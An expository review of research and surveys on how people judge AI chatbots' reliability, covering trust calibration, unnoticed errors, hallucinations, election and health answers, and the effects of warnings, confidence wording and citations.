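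A newer experiment found less sign of projection. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. They bid an average of 23 cents after seeing it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants may have had less need to use human difficulty as a guide because the pattern of errors was fairly easy to spot and they saw a summary of the results.

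Bids were only slightly lower when the tool had failed more often in the demonstration. They averaged 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. If the tool worked as often for participants as it had in the demonstration, the chance to use it was worth 45 and 25 cents, respectively. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own ability.

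The tasks that are hard for newer models still differ from those that are hard for people, as Kelly and colleagues' test showed. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 language models averaged 100% on addition but 27% on counting zeros. Even tasks that look alike to a person can differ in difficulty for a model. *Large Language Models* (2024) cites an older model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Someone who tested it with a few temperatures would have wrongly concluded that it could do this kind of calculation.

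### Carrying an impression from one task to another

Chatbots do many jobs through the same text box, which makes it easy to form a single opinion of how well they do all those jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work on three tasks with a simulated AI scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures.

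Participants whose estimates of the AI's accuracy were 10 points higher than other people's at the end of one task began the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher. This may be partly because some people are optimists who give high estimates throughout. Within each task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. If the evidence justified a drop from 60% to 50%, they would typically stop at around 55%.

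Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would judge an AI afresh on each task. That seems too strict, because real systems' abilities are somewhat related, so good grammar is weak evidence of good travel advice. But users can give that evidence too much weight. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

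*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes a seemingly opposite problem. People who reliably catch a chatbot's errors in their own field often still trust it in fields they don't know. This is called Gell-Mann amnesia, a term the novelist Michael Crichton coined for newspaper readers who find an article on their own subject full of mistakes, then turn the page and believe the rest. Both findings can be true if about a third of an impression carries over to the next task, because a good experience will then inflate expectations somewhat and most of the lesson from a bad one will be lost.

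### Errors that users never notice

In most of these experiments, participants found out whether each answer was right. Ordinary users often don't. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. The user recognises 3 of the errors and assumes that the other 97 answers are right. The chatbot is 90% accurate, but the user's experience suggests 97%:

apparent accuracy = 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed) = 1 − (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.97

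More use won't correct this. After 1,000 answers, the user will have noticed about 30 of the 100 errors, and will still estimate that the AI is right 97% of the time, but with more confidence.

Users are also more likely to miss errors on subjects they don't know well. Suppose that 30 of the 100 questions were about the user's own profession, and that the chatbot got 10% wrong both on those and on the rest. If the user catches all 3 errors about the profession and none of the other 7, the chatbot will seem 90% reliable on the user's profession and perfect on everything else.

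Users may even prefer the less accurate of two chatbots. If one makes 6 errors in 100 answers, all so absurd that the user spots every one, it will seem 94% accurate. It will seem worse than a chatbot that makes 10 errors if the user notices fewer than 6 of them.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a reaction of this kind in a field experiment with Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its useless answers. Some were understandable misreadings, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. Others were bizarre, such as recommending a brand of baby food. Both kinds were equally useless, but the bizarre ones reduced trust by 75% more. Of the parents who saw bizarre errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw understandable ones. Yet most of Dewey's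 answers were very useful. Bizarre errors are also less likely to do harm, since no parent will mistake advice about baby food for advice about car seats.

Fluent writing makes errors harder to notice. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating a chatbot's answers accepted them less critically the more convincing they sounded.

Even when people doubt an answer, they may not trust the system less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some participants had an assistant that argued for false claims, and others had one that argued for true claims. Without feedback on who was right, participants were harder to persuade of the false claims, but by the end, those whose assistant argued for them trusted it as much as the others trusted theirs. One possible reason is that people want outside confirmation before they blame the assistant.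 If so, even the 3 errors that the user in the example recognised might not lower their trust much.

### What frequent users report

In 2025 YouGov asked Britons who use AI to find facts how often they had come across hallucinations. Among those who used it for this daily, 33% said very or fairly often and 11% said never. Among everyone who used AI for fact-finding, 23% said very or fairly often and 17% said never.

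These answers can only cover errors that people noticed. Suppose someone asks five factual questions a day and 1% of the answers are false. The chance of getting through 100 days without a false answer is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Some of the one in nine may have only just started using AI every day, or may ask only easy questions. But many have probably received false answers without realising it, although the survey can't show how many.

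People who used AI every day to look up facts noticed more errors than those who did so occasionally, but they also trusted AI more than most people did. Of these daily users, 43% rated chatbots 6 or higher out of 10 as a source of factual information, compared with 14% of all AI users and 3% of people who had never used AI. Regular use may build trust, or people who distrust chatbots may stop using them.

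Among fact-finders, 21% of those who often noticed hallucinations gave a rating of 6 or more, compared with 35% of those who noticed them rarely or never. Catching errors may well lower trust, but people who already distrust AI probably check more of its answers and so catch more errors, which would produce the same pattern.

### Looking for faults on purpose

For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 people in the US investigated whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. They held 551 conversations with it and flagged any such answers they found. Overall, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

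According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated the session as their own test of the chatbot and took the absence of glitches as a sign that it was reliable. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and could easily miss subtler biases.

Failing to find a bias in a chatbot is some evidence that it has none, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a serious bias, and that an amateur would expose such a bias in 10% of conversations. Two conversations that reveal no bias, about the average number in the study, are 1/0.9², or 1.23, times as likely if the chatbot is free of the bias. They should raise the person's belief that it is free of the bias only from 50% to 55%.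 If a professional tester had an 80% chance of exposing the bias in each conversation, two such conversations would raise that belief to 96%.

Trust also rose among people who did find problems, perhaps because they had expected worse. Tolsdorf and colleagues report that participants often failed to find the issues they were looking for. The researchers think participants relied on surface cues, especially how well the chatbot performed and how useful it was. A pleasant conversation without any probing might have raised the ratings just as much. Participants were looking largely for unfairness and harmful content, so the result doesn't show how searching for factual errors would affect their trust.

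Correcting a system's mistakes can have the opposite effect. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports that when a task had objectively right answers, people who gave the system feedback trusted it less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. They were probably focusing on its mistakes, whereas Tolsdorf and colleagues' participants saw many helpful answers while looking for bad ones.

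### How people respond to hallucinations

People who know they have received a false answer often keep trusting the chatbot. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used them, 68% said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a large one.

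Some of those large losses had little to do with experience. The survey included an example of a hallucination, and at least two participants seem to have lost trust after reading it. One, whose own use of the chatbot had apparently not had this effect, wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

Many participants said their trust or their checking depended on what was at stake. One trusted ChatGPT "100%" when it was fine to be wrong, but only 70–80% when the information had to be correct. 38% said they always checked its answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never. Some who said they checked everything also admitted to relying uncritically on summaries.

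Ryser and colleagues call this calibrated trust, but it is closer to calibrated reliance. A chatbot isn't more accurate when an answer matters less. It makes sense to check important answers more carefully, but people can do that without knowing how often the chatbot is right. Testing whether their trust was calibrated would require comparing it with the chatbot's error rate on each participant's tasks, which a survey of this kind cannot do. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not apply to the wider public.

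### How earlier accounts shape experience

People usually come to a chatbot with expectations, and those expectations affect what they learn from it. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants estimated the AI's accuracy before they had seen it do anything. Their estimates were about 8 points higher for each extra point of general trust in automation, measured on a five-point scale. In Tolsdorf and colleagues' study, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start flagged fewer problems.

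A strong expectation can persist despite a fair amount of evidence, even if people reason well. Suppose an enthusiast's follower expects a chatbot to be right 95% of the time and a critic's reader expects 50%, and each is as confident as if they had already seen 100 answers. Both then see the same 20 answers, 18 of them right. Under Bayes' rule, the follower's estimate becomes (95 + 18)/120, or 94%, and the reader's becomes (50 + 18)/120, or 57%. After 1,000 answers, with 900 right, their estimates would be about 90% and 86%. Experience would eventually bring their estimates together if they saw the same answers and noticed the same errors.

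People may interpret AI's errors differently depending on whose views they follow. Someone who follows an AI enthusiast might blame a wrong answer on a badly worded question, while someone who reads a critic might take it as proof that the critic was right. This is plausible, but the studies by Biswas and by Tolsdorf can't confirm it because they measured how trusting people were, not which accounts of AI they had heard.

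Anthis and colleagues asked participants how often they read or watched anything about AI, including news, films and product descriptions. Among those who saw the tool fail on five simple diagrams, people who rarely or never read or watched such material bid about 9 cents less than the others. Perhaps they had not heard that AI can fail at easy things, and so took the errors more seriously. But this analysis was exploratory, and people who see little about AI may differ in other ways.

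A good first experience can also lead people to trust a chatbot despite a bad opinion of AI. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps voters compare parties, most interviewees knew that such systems had limitations, but few doubted what it told them. One had a negative attitude to AI and had never used a language model, yet trusted the chatbot because it seemed competent. Nobody could recall a specific falsehood, though they may just not have noticed any.

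Earlier accounts probably also influence which tasks people try. Someone who has heard that chatbots invent references may never ask for one, and so will not find out if a newer version does better. Someone who expects too much will keep getting answers, and some will be visibly wrong. Low expectations could therefore last longer than high ones, though none of these studies followed people long enough to test this. There is a hint of it in the parenting experiment, where only 1.3% of the parents who saw bizarre errors used Dewey afterwards, compared with 3.3% of those who saw understandable ones. Very few in either group had a chance to discover that Dewey was usually right.

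People may also give up too quickly on using AI for a task. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which users who saw a system's weaknesses early later underestimated it. It also cites work in which people tended to decide that a language model either could or could not do something. A user who decides after one bad answer that a chatbot can't do spreadsheets has no reason to try again when the company releases a new model a few months later.

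## How public trust compares with measured reliability

Most surveys of public trust in AI record what people think of AI but not how well the systems perform, so they can't show whether anyone's trust is too high or too low. People still often claim that the public as a whole trusts AI too much, or too little, and they can find a survey to support either claim. Such claims also leave out differences between systems, since the same person can expect too much of one chatbot and too little of another.

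### Opinions about AI in general

In Pew's February 2026 survey of US adults, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, but only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). An enthusiast could cite the 16% to argue that people trust AI too little, and a critic could cite the 49% to argue that they rely on it too much, but Pew did not ask in either case how often AI is right.

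People who expect AI to do harm don't necessarily distrust its answers. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to have a negative effect on both society and themselves, but also more likely to use it.

Respondents also had different things in mind when they thought of AI. When Pew asked which technology came to mind first, about three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Survey results on trust in "AI" combine all these people's answers.

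People may avoid chatbots without thinking them inaccurate. Six in ten non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use chatbots, and fewer called accuracy or privacy a major reason. Someone who has no use for a chatbot may still judge its reliability well.

However, people's general attitudes toward AI do correlate with their reliance on it. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report on a June Pew survey of 3,488 adults. Among people who were more excited than concerned about AI, 60% used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Enthusiasm may lead people to try chatbots, or good experiences may make them enthusiastic. Either way, the gap doesn't show which group was making the better decision.

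### Trust in AI's answers about news

Survey questions about a particular kind of answer, such as news, are more informative. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveys news audiences around the world each year. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the *Digital News Report 2026*, found that 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Only about one person in ten used a chatbot for news each week, so the 20% mostly reflects the views of people who don't. In the UK, only 4% used chatbots for news and 6% trusted their answers, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

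Trust figures are percentages of people, which are easy to confuse with percentages of answers. If 20% of people trust chatbots, that doesn't mean the public expects 20% of their answers to be right. Suppose chatbots answered 90% of news questions correctly and everyone knew it. If 20% of people thought that was enough to call them trustworthy and the rest wanted 99%, a survey would find 20% trust, although nobody would be trusting chatbots too much or too little.

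*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in a Pew survey in August 2026, 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% never did. Of those who ever did, 57% said they at least sometimes came across information they thought was inaccurate. According to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter about AI, 29% found it easy to tell what was true, 36% found it difficult and 34% were not sure. Many of these users clearly don't accept everything they read, but they may have missed some false statements and mistaken some true ones for false.

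Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of people at least sometimes see the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. The newsletter Plainspoke reports that 58% of people who had seen the summaries trusted them at least somewhat, up from 53% in 2025, and comments that "trust may be running ahead of proof". It also points out that Pew did not check whether the summaries were right. The summaries may have become more accurate over the same year, which could justify the extra trust.

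NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The test compared the accuracy of chatbots, AI summaries and ordinary search results on false stories spread by foreign governments. The chatbots mostly rejected the falsehoods and did better than search engines. The AI summaries did worse than search engines but still rejected the falsehoods more often than not.

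*How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans at least sometimes turn to a search engine for news, often because they want to verify a story or find more detail on it. On the kind of story NPR tested, someone who avoids chatbots and reads only the summary above the search results may be choosing the less reliable source. However, NPR's experiment used only stories designed to deceive, so it provides little evidence about ordinary news.

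### Whether people check the answers

How people use an answer might reveal their trust better than what they say about it. Many people say they verify AI search answers, especially on health and politics, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). They describe the AI answer as a first pass to confirm with other sources. But these are self-reports, and people may exaggerate how careful they are.

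The institute's 2026 survey asked how often people clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents said they did so always or often. Only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so the share among users was about 4/9, or 44% (37% to 53%, allowing for rounding in both figures). The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* does not separate users from all respondents when it reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news but "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources". A reader would conclude that users almost never look at the sources, when over a third of them say they regularly do.

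Among chatbot users who clicked through, 51% said they wanted more detail, so people who click are not always checking. These users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source, but the survey can't show how often they found a mistake.

Whether an answer is worth checking also depends on the consequences of an error. Suppose it takes a voter one minute to look up a polling place on the official website, and going to the wrong one wastes an hour. Looking it up is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1/60, or about 1.7%, so a voter who thinks a chatbot is right 95% of the time should check. Someone settling a friendly argument about a film might reasonably not check, even if they trusted the chatbot less and thought its answer had a 20% chance of being wrong.

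The Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess the reliability of a news source. If the chatbot is less reliable than the source, checking this way could make people's beliefs less accurate.

### How to test whether trust is too high

To find out whether someone trusts an AI system too much, researchers need to compare how accurate the person expects it to be with how accurate it is on the same questions. They could ask people how many of 100 questions about polling places a chatbot would get right, then give the chatbot those questions. They would need to use the product and settings that people had in mind, and questions like the ones people really ask.

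A more detailed test asks people to estimate the chance that each individual answer is right. Researchers can then group answers that received similar estimates and compare the average estimate in each group with the share that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average estimate − share right|)

Suppose a participant gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 60% chance, and 70% of the answers in each group are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. The formula doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, so researchers have to check that separately. Here they were too high for the first group and too low for the second.

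If 70 of the 100 answers were right, a participant who gave every answer a 70% chance of being right would have no calibration error, but would not know which ones to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

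### What language models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history or to trivia questions with short answers.

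The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave its chosen answer. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

| Model and questions | Answers that were right | Discrimination by the model's own confidence | Discrimination by people |
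|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people reading the models' explanations did so only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, in which people's estimates of the models' accuracy were further off than the models' own confidence. People mostly overestimated the models. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was about 29 points, and it was no smaller among those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

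The researchers then varied the explanations. The model began by stating that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell whether it was correct. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the model's answer and how sure it was, a difference that could easily be chance. People gave lower estimates when the wording was "not sure" than when it was "sure", but the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence, so it was often misleading.

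To see what honest wording would do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. For all three models, people's estimates in those cases were closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording was dependable throughout. People who did might learn to notice the wording more, or they might tire of reading "I am not sure" and ignore it.

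Better estimates did not improve participants' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell from the honest wording which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to correct them. Outside an experiment, they could have looked the answers up.

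The study by Steyvers and colleagues is good evidence that people could not tell these models' right answers from their wrong ones, but weaker evidence that people overtrust chatbots in everyday life. The models did so badly because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence. Suppose a model gets 75% of everyday questions right but only 55% of the study's questions. Someone who expects 75% from their own use will seem to overestimate the model by 20 points, even though they are correct about the questions they normally ask.

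All three models are also obsolete. If people's expectations have stayed the same while models have improved, people now overestimate models less and may underestimate them on some tasks. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people bid less for a diagram tool than its success rate in the demonstration seemed to justify, which hints at undertrust. People could still struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones after they stop overestimating models, because newer models' wrong answers are also fluent and well explained.

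### Voting information

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a nonprofit tested five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) and two AI features in Google's search engine on questions that voters were asking. The researchers took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which made them similar to what people type. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*.

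In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. Across all the election questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes an earlier study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. Counting incomplete answers as failures produces a higher figure, so the two results don't show that the systems improved in the autumn.

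The products behind the 13.9% average also differed widely. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If the sample covered all seven products equally, the other four must have averaged about 7%. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* that Anthropic thought some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results from the ordinary website.

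In three states, the researchers also asked some questions in Spanish. Of these attempts to get voting information, 32% produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal can't mislead voters, but they have to find the information somewhere else.

A voter who expected 86% of answers to be right would have matched the average almost exactly, but would have overestimated Claude by about 19 points and underestimated ChatGPT by about 4. The average voter who consulted a chatbot probably encountered an error rate below the 13.9% average, because many more Americans use ChatGPT than Claude or Copilot.

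Voters' expectations are less clear. In October, Pew asked 5,273 adults whether and why they were using chatbots for election information, and only 8% said they were (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of these, 40% wanted information about registration, polling places or postal voting (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026), which works out at about 3% of all adults. Of the same 8%, 71% used chatbots to check claims they had heard elsewhere, so they presumably thought the answers were useful.

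These figures don't establish whether people trust chatbots too much or too little. The 92% who didn't ask a chatbot may have thought chatbots unreliable, or may have already known where to vote. Those who did ask may have expected mistakes and confirmed the answer on an official website. The test results are a good reason to check, since a 5.9% chance of being misled is well above the 1.7% at which a one-minute check became worthwhile in the earlier example.

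### Health advice and breast screening

Most people who use chatbots for health find the information at least somewhat helpful. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as working out the cause of symptoms or understanding lab results. Of these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful.

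Pew's survey asked about helpfulness, and an answer can help by being quick, free or easy to understand. It didn't measure how many of the answers were right. Comparing it with the Oxford experiment, in which people using chatbots identified the medical condition less than 35% of the time, therefore doesn't establish that users are badly deceived. Explaining a lab result is also a different task from diagnosing an illness, and the chatbots in the experiment dated from 2024.

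AI has improved on ordinary practice in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists working without it detected 73.8%. The AI-supported group had no more false alarms than the other group. It also had 12% fewer cancers found between screenings, although this difference could have been due to chance.

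These results describe radiologists working with AI, so they don't show how well the software would do alone. The 80.5% covers only women who had cancer, a minority of those who attend screening, so it is not the share of all scans that were read correctly.

Trust ratings give only a rough idea of what the public expects from AI in breast screening. In Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment, people trusted a program that detects cervical cancer slightly less than an experimental cancer treatment that didn't use AI. Because they rated a program for a different disease and did not estimate how many cancers it would find, their ratings can't show whether people trust AI in breast screening too much or too little. To find out, researchers would have to ask women how many cancers out of 100 they expect radiologists to find with AI and without it.

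The answers might not fit either label neatly. Suppose a woman expects two radiologists to find 95% of cancers and radiologists with AI to find 90%. She overestimates both and ranks them the wrong way round, so she might turn down the better method. Correcting the ranking would help her choose where to be screened, but she might still ignore a lump she found later because her scan had been clear. To decide what to do about the lump, she would need to know that even the AI-supported screening missed about one cancer in five.

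## What helps people judge AI reliability better

Most attempts to help people judge AI remind them that it makes mistakes, mark some answers as doubtful or teach them how language models work, without telling them how often AI is wrong on a given kind of task. These methods often make people trust AI less, which improves their judgment only if the answers they then reject are mostly wrong.

### How to tell whether a remedy works

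A remedy improves people's judgment if it makes them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. If it raises or lowers both together, it has only changed how much they trust AI overall. The invented numbers below show the difference. A good decision means relying on a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| What people see | Right answers they rely on | Wrong answers they rely on | Good decisions per 100 if the AI is right 50% of the time | Good decisions per 100 if it is right 90% of the time |
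|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 80% | 60% | 60 | 76 |
| A general warning | 60% | 40% | 60 | 60 |
| General reassurance | 90% | 70% | 60 | 84 |
| A cue that tracks errors | 80% | 30% | 75 | 79 |

With either the warning or the reassurance, the gap between people's reliance on right answers and their reliance on wrong ones stays at 20 points, so neither helps people tell them apart. The cue widens the gap to 50 points.

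Experiments often make half of the AI's answers wrong to have enough errors to study. The warning looks harmless in those experiments, because the wrong answers people avoid offset the right ones they ignore. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same warning leads people to make 16 fewer good decisions in every 100. Reassurance then produces the most good decisions, but it also leads people to act on 7 of the 10 wrong answers, compared with 3 for the cue. If acting on a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as ignoring a right one, the cue is clearly the best of the four.

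### General warnings

The most common remedy is a general warning, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI that may be wrong, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

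A more pointed reminder worked better on one task. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Others saw advice that highlighted words where the model's confidence was low, or reasoning that did not state the answer. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

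| What came with the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% |
| A reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted uncertain words | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% |

The reminder widened the gap from 10 points to 27. With highlighting, reliance on wrong advice fell by 18 points, but reliance on right advice also seems to have fallen by 14, which is close to blanket distrust.

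In the jar task, no remedy clearly helped people tell good advice from bad. The reminder's success was the only clear one among 12 comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if the effect was real, people saw the reminder only a few times, and Bo and colleagues point out that users may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

Longer warnings lowered trust in AI in an experiment with 500 people (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*). Most participants read a series of cards about the risks of language models, while the rest saw only a standard disclaimer. Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 on a five-point scale among those who read the cards and 3.13 among the others. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general, but explaining why the risks arise made no clear difference. The cards also made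 people favour search engines more for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

Zhou and colleagues describe this kind of warning as a way to correct excessive trust, but they didn't test whether participants accepted fewer wrong answers or rejected more right ones. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Some participants also doubted the examples, and one wrote that the AI in them gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used". People may stop paying attention to warnings that show mistakes they no longer see.

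Narrower warnings may discourage risky uses of AI without discouraging safer ones. In a trial with about 600 people, those who watched a short animation about using ChatGPT for health rated their intention to ask it riskier health questions at 2.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.12 in the comparison group. Both groups were equally willing to ask low-risk questions. The trial measured intentions rather than behavior, so this is only a promising sign.

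A specific warning can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. A brief warning that chatbots can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively cut the change in people's beliefs by about half. It did not significantly lower their trust in generative AI in general. But such a warning may make people less receptive to good arguments as well as bad ones. When DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about a chatbot's politics, the chatbot was less persuasive in arguing for views that most economists hold.

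### Doubt about a particular answer

A chatbot can also express doubt about some answers and not others. In September 2023, researchers working for a US technology company gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw an AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. People without the AI got 74% of the questions right, and people who saw its answers with no expression of doubt got 64%. When half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants got 73% right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" produced a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance.

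The researchers placed these phrases at random, so the phrases could not have shown people which answers were wrong. They probably helped by leading people to better sources. Participants said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the answers with "I'm not sure" and 23% of those without it. In an exploratory analysis, the phrase raised their accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it only from 92% to 89% when the AI was right.

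Labels had much less effect when people only had to rate an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot reply about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. Some replies were badly wrong, including one that gave five times the correct starting dose. Many replies carried a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the reply was right.

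People rated the accuracy of AI replies on a five-point scale. Replies marked as confident averaged 3.77 and the others 3.62, the same averages as for right and wrong replies, respectively. The meaningless label therefore influenced ratings about as much as whether a reply was right, and it raised ratings of right and wrong replies alike.

People also interpret such labels differently. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, so there was no need to check again.

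Everyday expressions of certainty also strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". These phrases are useful only if the model is right much more often when it sounds certain. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's own confidence. A company could build this match into a chatbot, but users can't tell from the wording whether it has.

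Citations can discourage people from checking AI answers, even though they are meant to make checking easier. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares doctors' responses to AI advice with and without a supporting citation. When the doctors had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their own answer 8% of the time without a citation and 65% with one. The difference between good and bad reliance was therefore 26 percentage points without a citation and 12 with one. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when sources were given. Citations may mislead people who see them but don't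 open them, though they help those who open one and find that it doesn't support the claim.

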